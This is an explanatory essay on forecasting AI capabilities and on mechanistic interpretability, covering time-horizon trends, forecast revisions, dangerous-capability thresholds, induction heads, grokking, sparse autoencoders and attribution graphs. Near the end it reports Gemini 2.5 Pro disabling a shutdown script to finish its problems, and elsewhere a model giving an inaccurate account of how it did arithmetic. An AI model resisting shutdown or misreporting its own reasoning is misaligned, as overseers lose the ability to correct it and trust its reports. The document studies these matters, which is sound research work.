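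Critics replied that the index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies with usable data, and that some of the tasks in the company data may be impossible. The last of these could matter a great deal at an 80% success rate. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to finish 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve with β = 1, it could do that only for tasks one sixteenth as long as its 50% horizon, compared with one quarter if every task were possible, so impossible tasks would explain a factor of four.

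Familiarity with the work could explain more of the gap. METR times newcomers, so if the companies' figures are based on employees who know the project, the same job would count as a shorter task. Together these effects might account for much of a 33-fold gap, but they don't explain why it is growing, unless they are growing too. METR has found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. Naam is probably right that a week-long horizon on METR's tasks does not mean a week of dependable office work, but the graph could still be right about tasks that a program can check.

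### A forecast overturned in three months

The AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. The group updated its forecasts in August 2026. By 10 November it had revised them again, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for that assessment.

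Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts.

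The group then moved its forecasts earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress, had previously given a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at nearly every task before 2028.

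Their methods did not agree closely. Extrapolating the productivity growth that employees reported gave mid-2028. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027. The group's detailed model, restricted to scenarios with the new speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. Lifland and colleagues could not work out why their earlier model had been wrong, so they could not be sure they had corrected the right part.

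The measurement behind the revision was also very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, a doubling of the pace implies an AI contribution of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The lower end of METR's range, 1.3, implies a contribution of 1.3^0.8, or about 1.2, which would be a much smaller surprise. METR's public time horizons don't settle the question. The doubling time reported in November was 3.6 months (about 110 days), which is longer than the 89 days that METR had calculated in January for models since 2024, though the two figures come from different tasks.

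If AI is speeding up AI research, it is wrong to extrapolate a constant doubling time, because each new model would help produce the next one sooner. The evidence so far makes such a speedup plausible at one company, but does not show how strong it is or how long it will last.

### Cyberattacks, biology and safety thresholds

The gap between benchmarks and office work matters less for some kinds of attack. An exploit either takes control of a program or it doesn't, so testers can score it automatically and developers can train models on similar tasks. In December 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. Only four months later, Mythos Preview succeeded at AISI's simulated 20-hour attack. One attack is too little evidence to estimate a new doubling time, but it gives defenders good reason not to rely on the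 eight-month estimate.

Scores on a fixed test, such as AISI's expert-level tasks, are even less useful. They show no trend while every model fails, and the test will soon be too easy to distinguish the best models. Time horizons partly avoid these problems because they combine tasks of very different lengths.

An average trend can also miss a jump in one dangerous skill. In Anthropic's Firefox experiment, working exploits rose from 2 to 181, so the odds of success rose at least 90-fold, assuming a similar number of attempts. On METR's curve with β = 1, the odds of success on a given task rise in proportion to the horizon, so a 90-fold rise would take about six and a half doublings, or nearly two years at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Anthropic reported the two exploit counts about a month apart.

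Biology is harder to track because the danger depends on laboratory work, which nobody can safely test all the way to a weapon. Evaluators rely instead on knowledge tests and on trials that measure how much a model helps a novice. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, expert virologists in 2025 scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. Once models do better than experts on such a test, a further rise in the score is weak evidence of greater danger. The danger then depends on whether the advice is enough for someone without laboratory skills, and the trials that measure this are too slow to repeat for every model.

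Developers' safety frameworks mostly use thresholds instead of trends. A company describes a dangerous level of capability in advance and commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. OpenAI's framework has a "High" level in biology for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar levels under other names. The definitions refer to real-world harm, so staff still have to decide what test result would show that a model has reached a level.

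Companies have sometimes added safeguards before they could tell whether a model had reached a dangerous capability threshold. Anthropic introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT Agent two months later. Neither company had shown that its model could do what the threshold described. Acting early reduces the risk of adding safeguards too late, but it also means that the date they were added doesn't reliably show when the model gained the capability.

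Trends are still useful for deciding how often to test and how early to raise an alarm. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy called for a full reassessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of improvements in post-training. In six months, a time horizon grows 1.8-fold if it doubles every seven months and 3.2-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. To get six months' notice, a company would need to set its alarm at about 55% of the dangerous horizon in the first case and 32% in the second. Neither margin would have covered the jump in exploit-writing ability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

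## Mechanisms worked out in small models

A trend line can miss a jump in ability, and it doesn't explain why the jump happens. In very small networks, researchers have sometimes found the reason by working out the calculation behind an ability and watching it form during training. Two unusually complete explanations show how language models continue a repeated pattern and how a tiny network learns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

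### How an induction head works

If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and then, some lines later, "Mrs" again, a reader who knew nothing about the story would guess that "Dursley" comes next. This guess follows a general rule, which is to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The rule continues A B … A with B for any A and B, so it works even on random tokens.

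Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers carry out this rule:

1. At B, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to the position just before. It copies information about A into the activations at B.
2. In a later layer, an induction head computes its key at B from those activations, so the key reflects the A that came before.
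3. At the second A, the induction head computes a query from the current token. This query matches the key at B, so most of the attention goes there.
4. The value at B carries the identity of B, and the head's output raises the score for B as the next token.

Each step is a known activity that leads to the next, as Machamer and colleagues' definition of a mechanism requires. The explanation also implies that induction heads should not form in a one-layer model, because no earlier head has added anything at B and the key there can reflect only B itself. Olsson and colleagues found none in their ordinary one-layer models.

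"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training. It measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as a model's loss on the 50th token of a passage minus its loss on the 500th. In models with two or more layers, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 as training went from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At 0.4, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same short period, and the overall loss briefly fell more steeply, leaving a visible bump in the loss curve.

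Predictions of individual tokens changed as the rule implies. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

### Interventions and larger models

The timing alone could not show that induction heads caused the improvement, since something else might have developed at the same moment. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the design of the network so that each head could mix the keys of neighbouring positions:

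new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Training sets s, between 0 and 1, for each head. If s is close to 0, the key at B is mostly the key of the A before it, so an induction head no longer needs an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

The researchers also removed individual attention heads from small trained models. In attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. The result is harder to interpret in ordinary transformers, where attention and MLP layers may produce in-context learning together.

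For models of up to 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 saved versions of each and could not run the removal experiments, so the evidence there is mostly that the same changes happen at the same time. They suggest a plausible alternative, that the bump may mark the point at which a model first learns to combine heads across layers in any way. Large models have many more heads, so combinations other than induction could account for much of the improvement.

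Later experiments support a causal role for induction heads in somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off every induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing when they predicted artificial sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

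Whether induction heads explain most in-context learning depends on how researchers measure that learning. Olsson and colleagues used the loss on later tokens, but many users care about few-shot prompting, where the model picks up a task from solved examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified the heads that matter most for such tasks in GPT-J, and some of them did not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared induction heads with these "function-vector" heads in three kinds of transformer. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. For predicting later tokens, induction heads eventually mattered more in the two kinds with modified designs. The original mechanism has held up well, but the claim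 that it explains most in-context learning now looks too broad.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

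The network soon got every training pair right by memorising the answers, so its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100%, a delayed generalisation called grokking.

By studying the parameters, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It represents each number a as an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, the frequency. The network first looks up the sine and cosine of each input's angle. Attention and the second part of the layer then multiply these together to get the sine and cosine of the sum:

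cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, where the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Taking the remainder requires no separate step, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

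The calculation is easy to do by hand for modulus 6 with k = 1, where each number is 60° further round the circle. To add 4 and 5, take the angles 240° and 300°. The cosine of the sum is (−0.5)(0.5) − (−0.866)(−0.866) = −1, and the sine is (−0.866)(0.5) + (−0.5)(−0.866) = 0. That is the point at 180°, and the scores are:

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
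| Score | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The highest score is at 3, which is the remainder when 9 is divided by 6.

With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At the other four frequencies it scores −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the right answer totals 5, because all five cosines reach their maximum together only at the right answer.

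Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network depended on this calculation. When they removed the ten directions in the activations that carry the five sines and five cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer equal probability (4.73). When they removed everything except those directions, the loss halved. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with the trigonometric formulas that approximated them, and the loss rose by only 3%. This explanation would satisfy even Kaplan and Craver's strict standard, because its variables correspond to parts of the network and its equations to what those parts do.

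### Hidden progress before the jump

Once they knew the mechanism, the researchers could measure how much of it was already present in earlier saved versions of the network. They split the output scores into a part made up of the five key frequencies and a remainder. The restricted loss uses only the key-frequency part, so it falls as the circuit improves. The excluded loss uses only the remainder, and only on the training pairs. It is low while the network can answer those pairs from memory and rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit.

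| Phase | Passes through the data | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For about 8,000 passes, then, the network was building a general method without any visible effect on its test results. Gradual changes inside a network can suddenly change its behaviour. Suppose the circuit gives the right answer a lead of 3 points, but the remains of memorisation add 10 points to a wrong answer, so the network gets the sum wrong. If the lead steadily grows to 8 points while the boost to the wrong answer shrinks to 6, the network will start to get the sum right, along with many others at about the same time.

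Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of emergence, that all-or-nothing scoring creates the jumps, does not work here because test loss is a continuous score and it also stayed high. Seeing the progress required a measure that separated the circuit from the memorised answers.

The network moved from memory to the circuit because of weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. In this experiment, weight decay alone would have halved a parameter about every 700 steps. For the same training loss, memorisation needs larger parameters than the circuit, so weight decay favours the circuit. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar pressure did not grok. The amount of data also mattered, as the network generalised immediately when trained on 60% or more of the pairs but had not generalised after 40,000 passes when trained on 20% or less. One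 likely reason is that memorising more pairs requires larger parameters, while the circuit can use the same parameters however many pairs there are.

This account has also led to successful predictions of new effects. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic research, Varma and colleagues used the competition between memorising and generalising circuits to predict in 2023 that a network that had already generalised would go back to memorising if trained further on too little data, and that some networks would generalise late and only partly. They then observed both effects. These successful predictions are better evidence for the mechanism than its fit to the original experiment.

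Grokking in this narrow sense requires many passes through limited data, unlike most language-model pretraining. Olsson and colleagues never trained their models on the same text twice, but induction heads still formed abruptly, so sudden learning does not depend on memorising the training data first.

### Different algorithms with the same answers

When Nanda and colleagues repeated the training with other random seeds, the networks used different frequencies but the same algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this algorithm the Clock and reports that networks learned a different one, the Pizza, when their attention was fixed to give every position equal weight. The Clock has to multiply numbers from two positions. Attention can do this, but a network with fixed attention can more easily add them.

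The Pizza also places numbers on a circle, but then it takes the midpoint between the two inputs. With modulus 6, the midpoint of 4 and 5 is directly below the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, is directly above it. Every possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can work out the answer from the line on which the midpoint falls. The resulting score for an answer c is approximately

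|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is zero when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then the centre, which lies on every line. With modulus 6, the pairs 1 and 4 and 2 and 5 both have this midpoint, so it can't distinguish their sums, which are 5 and 1. Using several frequencies solves this problem, because inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In a Pizza network trained on modulus 59, one circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy, three gave 91.4%, and the full network gave 100%.

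A Clock network and a Pizza network with perfect accuracy give the same answers, but with different confidence. The Pizza network's score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the two inputs, while the Clock network's did not. Carefully measuring outputs can therefore help identify a mechanism, as Williams and colleagues argue.

Many networks fitted neither description neatly. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in the clean circles that both algorithms use. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not analyse in detail. Even for a task this simple, a complete explanation of one network could easily be wrong for another.

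*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that these differences are less deep than they seem. It compares the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 5 is odd and divisible by 3, for example, it must be 3. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use in this way, so a network uses an approximate version. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and only the right answer is in every group. In this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for both kinds of network.

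The more abstract description covers more networks but leaves out some details that matter for prediction. It explains why a few frequencies are enough, but predicting which sums a damaged network would get wrong still requires knowing whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

Other recent evidence is mixed on whether different networks learn the same mechanism. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that the training method changes how many frequencies a network spreads the calculation across. After ordinary training, networks needed 6.7 frequencies on average to keep 95% of their accuracy, compared with 9.3 after training with an alternative rule. McCracken and colleagues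 also describe a disagreement over networks that combine permutations. One team proposed a general algorithm for these networks, and another trained the same networks and found a different mechanism.

### Measuring progress in advance

A progress measure is useful as a warning only if someone can calculate it before the jump. Nanda and colleagues took their key frequencies from the finished network, and these differ from run to run. They also describe a version that avoids this by calculating the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest. An observer could track this version during training, but would need to know in advance that the network would use frequencies.

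Multiplication modulo a prime shows how much depends on that knowledge. Researchers who looked for ordinary frequencies in networks trained on it found nearly all of them and concluded that the algorithm was harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had used the wrong set of frequencies. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Describing the numbers by their exponents reveals a few clear frequencies again. A progress measure based on the ordinary frequencies would probably have missed this circuit while it formed.

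Another option is to derive the measure from the task. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) builds versions of the restricted and excluded loss for a task whose correct answers form a checkerboard, without reverse-engineering the network. This approach requires an exact rule for the correct answer, which nobody has for writing software exploits. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that don't need such a rule and reports that they detected hidden progress on several tasks, though they give less information about what the network is learning.

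General measures can also fail to predict the jump. The overall size of the parameters usually changes only during or after it, according to *ILDR* (2026). Nanda and colleagues' measures did not predict when it would happen either. All five of their main runs had memorised the data by about pass 1,400 but generalised at different times. The researchers had no theory of how complete a circuit must be before the jump.

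In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that a simple equation predicts when induction heads form from the amount of text in each training step and the length of the passages, regardless of model size. This is a phenomenological law about the timing of a mechanism. It predicts the same time for every run with the same settings, so it cannot explain why the heads form earlier in some of those runs than in others.

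*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) used the mechanism to predict when individual training runs would gain an ability. Because an induction head depends on a previous-token head, the previous-token head should appear first. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings on an artificial language and set off an alarm when a previous-token head's score passed a fixed threshold. The ability to continue repeated sequences appeared a median of 975 steps later, about 15% of the training time up to that point. The runs gained the ability in almost exactly the same order as their alarms. An alarm based on loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

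Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new runs. The forecast range contained the true time in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a new language. However, halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between the alarm and the ability. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came after 84% of the training time needed for the ability to appear, so an alarm at step 5,500 would predict the ability at about step 6,500.

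The alarm could also give false positives. Howe designed a language in which knowing the previous token was useful in itself, and trained 10 models on it in conditions where induction could not develop. Previous-token heads formed and the alarm went off in all 10. When the alarm also required early signs of the copying behaviour, it gave no false positives, and it still gave a median of 1,900 steps of notice in models that could learn induction. A part that is necessary for an ability may form for some other reason, so its presence alone does not show that the ability will develop.

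The order also holds in models that Howe did not train. After 1 billion training tokens, OLMo-2, an openly released language model, had a previous-token head but could not yet continue repeated sequences. Researchers can use that head as an alarm for this ability only because they already knew which two heads the ability needs. To build a similar alarm for exploit-writing, they would first have to find a component that exploit-writing depends on and that forms well before it.

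## Mechanistic study of large models

Finding the parts that an ability depends on is much harder in a large language model than in a one-layer network trained on modular addition. A large model has too many parts to study them all, and most serve more than one function. Researchers therefore use approximations, which have explained some individual answers well but leave most of what large models do unexplained.

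### Why large models are harder to take apart

Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 5,120 heads in total. A researcher who explained one head every day would need 14 years. Each layer also has a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately and contains thousands of neurons.

Explaining the neurons one by one would not help much anyway, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. Suppose that a layer's activations consist of only two numbers, and that the model stores three features as directions 120° apart:

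d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

All three features change the first number, so that number alone isn't enough to identify which of them is present. A later layer can still identify the feature by comparing the activations with each direction. If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). Multiplying them by each direction, number by number, and adding the products gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the other two, and the layer can discard the negative results. But if all three features are present, they cancel out, and the activations are the same as if none were present.

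Superposition works only when few features are active at once. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.01. With 100 other features active, the combined interference is about 0.1, which is small compared with a signal of 1. With 10,000 active, it would be as large as the signal.

Removing parts, the standard test of a mechanism, is also less reliable in large models because of self-repair. When one part is removed, later parts compensate for it. Suppose one head adds 3 points to the right answer's score, and a later head adds 2 points only when the first is missing. Removing the first head lowers the score by only 1 point, so the experiment greatly understates that head's importance.

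Current models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools such as web search. The network runs once for each token, the token is chosen partly at random, and tool results come from outside the model. A complete explanation of one token might therefore do little to explain why an agent made a decision after an hour of work.

### A circuit in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale*, applied the existing methods to Chinchilla to study how it answers multiple-choice questions, an ability that smaller versions lacked. On MMLU, Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter version did so 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, but reached 32% when the researchers scored the text of the options instead of the letters. The smaller model seems to have had some of the knowledge but been unable to use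 it to choose the right letter.

The researchers used activation patching: they ran the model on one question and replaced a component's output with its output on another question with a different right answer. If this moved the model towards the second answer, the component carried information about which option was right. They found 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) that together produced 80% of the direct boost to the right letter. Replacing the outputs of all 45 recovered most of the model's accuracy.

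The most informative of these were the "correct letter" heads. Their work, in simplified form, has four steps:

1. Earlier heads copy information from the text of the right option to the final position.
2. A correct letter head uses that information to compute a query that means roughly "the second item in the list".
3. The key at each letter reflects its place in the list, so this query matches the key at B.
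4. The value at B carries the identity of the letter, and the head raises the score for B.

If this account were complete, it would also apply to lists with other labels. On ordinary questions, Lieberum and colleagues could compress the queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads less effective. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the benefit. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads' queries and keys therefore depended partly on the particular letters A to D. The researchers had found components with real effects, but their description of them was too general. A safety team would run the same risk if it identified a mechanism in tests and assumed it worked the same way in new situations.

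### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The Chinchilla circuit consists of whole heads and MLPs, each of which may have many other jobs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks activations down into smaller units. It is a second network, and its input is the list of activations x at one position in one layer of the model. It calculates

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

The list f contains one number for each feature in a large dictionary, and most of these numbers are zero. Each column of V is a feature's direction. The SAE adds up the directions of the active features, in proportion to their strength, to produce x̂, an approximate copy of the original activations. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

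|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the numbers in f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which favours explanations that use few features. (Researchers also have to keep the directions at a fixed length, or the SAE could evade the penalty by using long directions and small numbers.)

In the example with three directions, the activations (1, 0) equal both d₁ and 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃. Neither description has any error, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the description with one feature. A larger λ leaves fewer active features for a person to interpret but usually increases the error.

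The SAE's features come without labels, so researchers infer what each one represents from the passages of text that activate it most strongly. If those passages are all about Texas, for instance, researchers call it a "Texas" feature. The label may be too broad or too narrow, as it was for Chinchilla's correct letter heads, and even a good label doesn't explain how the model uses the feature.

### From features to an attribution graph

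Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that circuits built from SAE features are hard to trace through MLPs, because a feature is usually a combination of many neurons and each neuron responds nonlinearly to its input. They instead use a transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using a few active features. Researchers can then follow the effects of one feature on another without working through all the neurons in between.

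*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read activations in one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The researchers built a replacement model by substituting these features for the MLPs. For an 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The researchers left out the easiest predictions, which made the test harder.

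To explain one answer, they construct an attribution graph:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record which features are active, typically about 100 per token.
2. They fix the attention patterns at the values from that run, so that the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple multiplication.
3. They add an error node wherever the features fail to reproduce the MLP's output. The corrected replacement now gives exactly the original answer.
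4. They draw an arrow from each feature to the later features and outputs it affects. The strength of the arrow is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting the two.
5. They remove the nodes and arrows that contribute little. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to raise the score for "Austin".

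The researchers tested whether the graph has the right mechanism by intervening on the original model, because the error nodes guarantee that the graph matches the original answer exactly even if its mechanism is wrong. When they replaced the model's "Texas" features with "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento". Across many prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The graphs are therefore a useful source of hypotheses, but each important link still needs its own test.

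### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one test, they asked the model to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its second line ended with "starving rabbit".

In the graph, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then contributed to the final word and also to the earlier word "like", which helped the line lead up to a comparison with a rabbit. The researchers had expected the model to choose plausible words and then choose a rhyming word only at the end, as a model that predicts one token at a time could do.

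When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The same kind of intervention at other positions had no effect. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the inserted word. This is strong evidence that the model can choose a word in advance and write a line that leads to it. It is less clear how often the model does this, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

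The model's arithmetic is messier than the single algorithm in the modular addition networks. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1, an explanation that would have misled anyone trying to predict its errors.

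### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model was doing.

Error nodes are one cause of failure. They affect other nodes, but nothing in the graph explains where they come from. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The features come from typical text and work badly on strange inputs. This is a serious weakness in a safety tool because attackers often use such inputs.

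Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves another gap. When an induction head continues a repeated phrase, the graph shows which earlier token led to the prediction but not why the model attended to that token, which is the central part of the mechanism. For the same reason, the graph of a multiple-choice answer omits the step in which the model picks the right option. The Chinchilla study explained more of that step with older methods.

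The replacement model can also match the original model's output while computing it differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a small logical network whose true circuit the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with direct links that gave the same outputs. Common sparsity penalties encourage this, and the paper gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. Someone who relied on a graph of the transcoder's circuit might intervene on a link that the original model doesn't have.

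Lindsey and colleagues think their method would probably miss important computations in a safety audit, so finding nothing wrong should only slightly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous.

### SAEs against simpler tools

Researchers also hoped SAEs would help with practical tasks, such as recognising harmful intent in a user's prompt. The simple method is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fitted weight and adds up the results. Researchers can fit the same kind of classifier to SAE features. Because features resemble human concepts, DeepMind's interpretability team expected such a classifier to work better on kinds of prompt not in its training data.

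When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in 2025, the SAE classifiers did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also need much less compute. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes another project in which SAEs looked promising several times, but each time the advantage disappeared once the researchers compared them with a strong simple method.

These results don't show that the features are meaningless. A probe needs labelled examples of something researchers already want to detect, whereas an SAE can reveal something they had not thought to look for. For example, researchers used SAEs to find features that track whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Increasing their activation can make a model produce made-up facts when it would otherwise decline to answer. But these results do undermine the hope that SAE features would be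 a better basis for most work on a model's internals.

### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team was "disappointed by the amount of progress" that it and others had made. It cited superposition, self-repair, the growing use of long reasoning and tools, and persistent SAE errors.

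The team also thought it had measured the wrong thing. It had spent much of 2024 reducing SAEs' reconstruction error without knowing how small the error had to be or what a given improvement would make possible. It now recommends choosing a "proxy task", a measurable problem on current models that resembles one expected in future models, and trying the simplest methods first. One of its examples is Anthropic's work on suppressing evaluation awareness, where a simple steering vector worked and SAEs did no better.

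Researchers can sometimes investigate a model's behavior most simply without examining its internals. DeepMind researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The experiment supports a harmless explanation in this case, though the approach depends on the written reasoning being informative.

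Critics of the pragmatic programme worry that it will stop producing understanding. They argue that researchers who choose projects for their expected usefulness will miss the discoveries that matter most, since nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. DeepMind's team leaves room for curiosity but aims to know within about two weeks whether an idea is working.

One of the team's examples supports the critics. A project on the character that chatbots present to users spent a month or two without a clear goal before it found a direction in the activations that corresponds to being an assistant. The team accepts that the project might have failed if it had started from a proxy task, but replies that only a few researchers, those with unusually good judgement or early access to new models, can reasonably work this way. That may be good advice for an individual, but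 if everyone followed it, the field would probably make fewer discoveries of this kind.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that understanding a mechanism can settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model is scheming. Gao also argues that this understanding should stay useful for longer, because researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when a new kind of model will break it.

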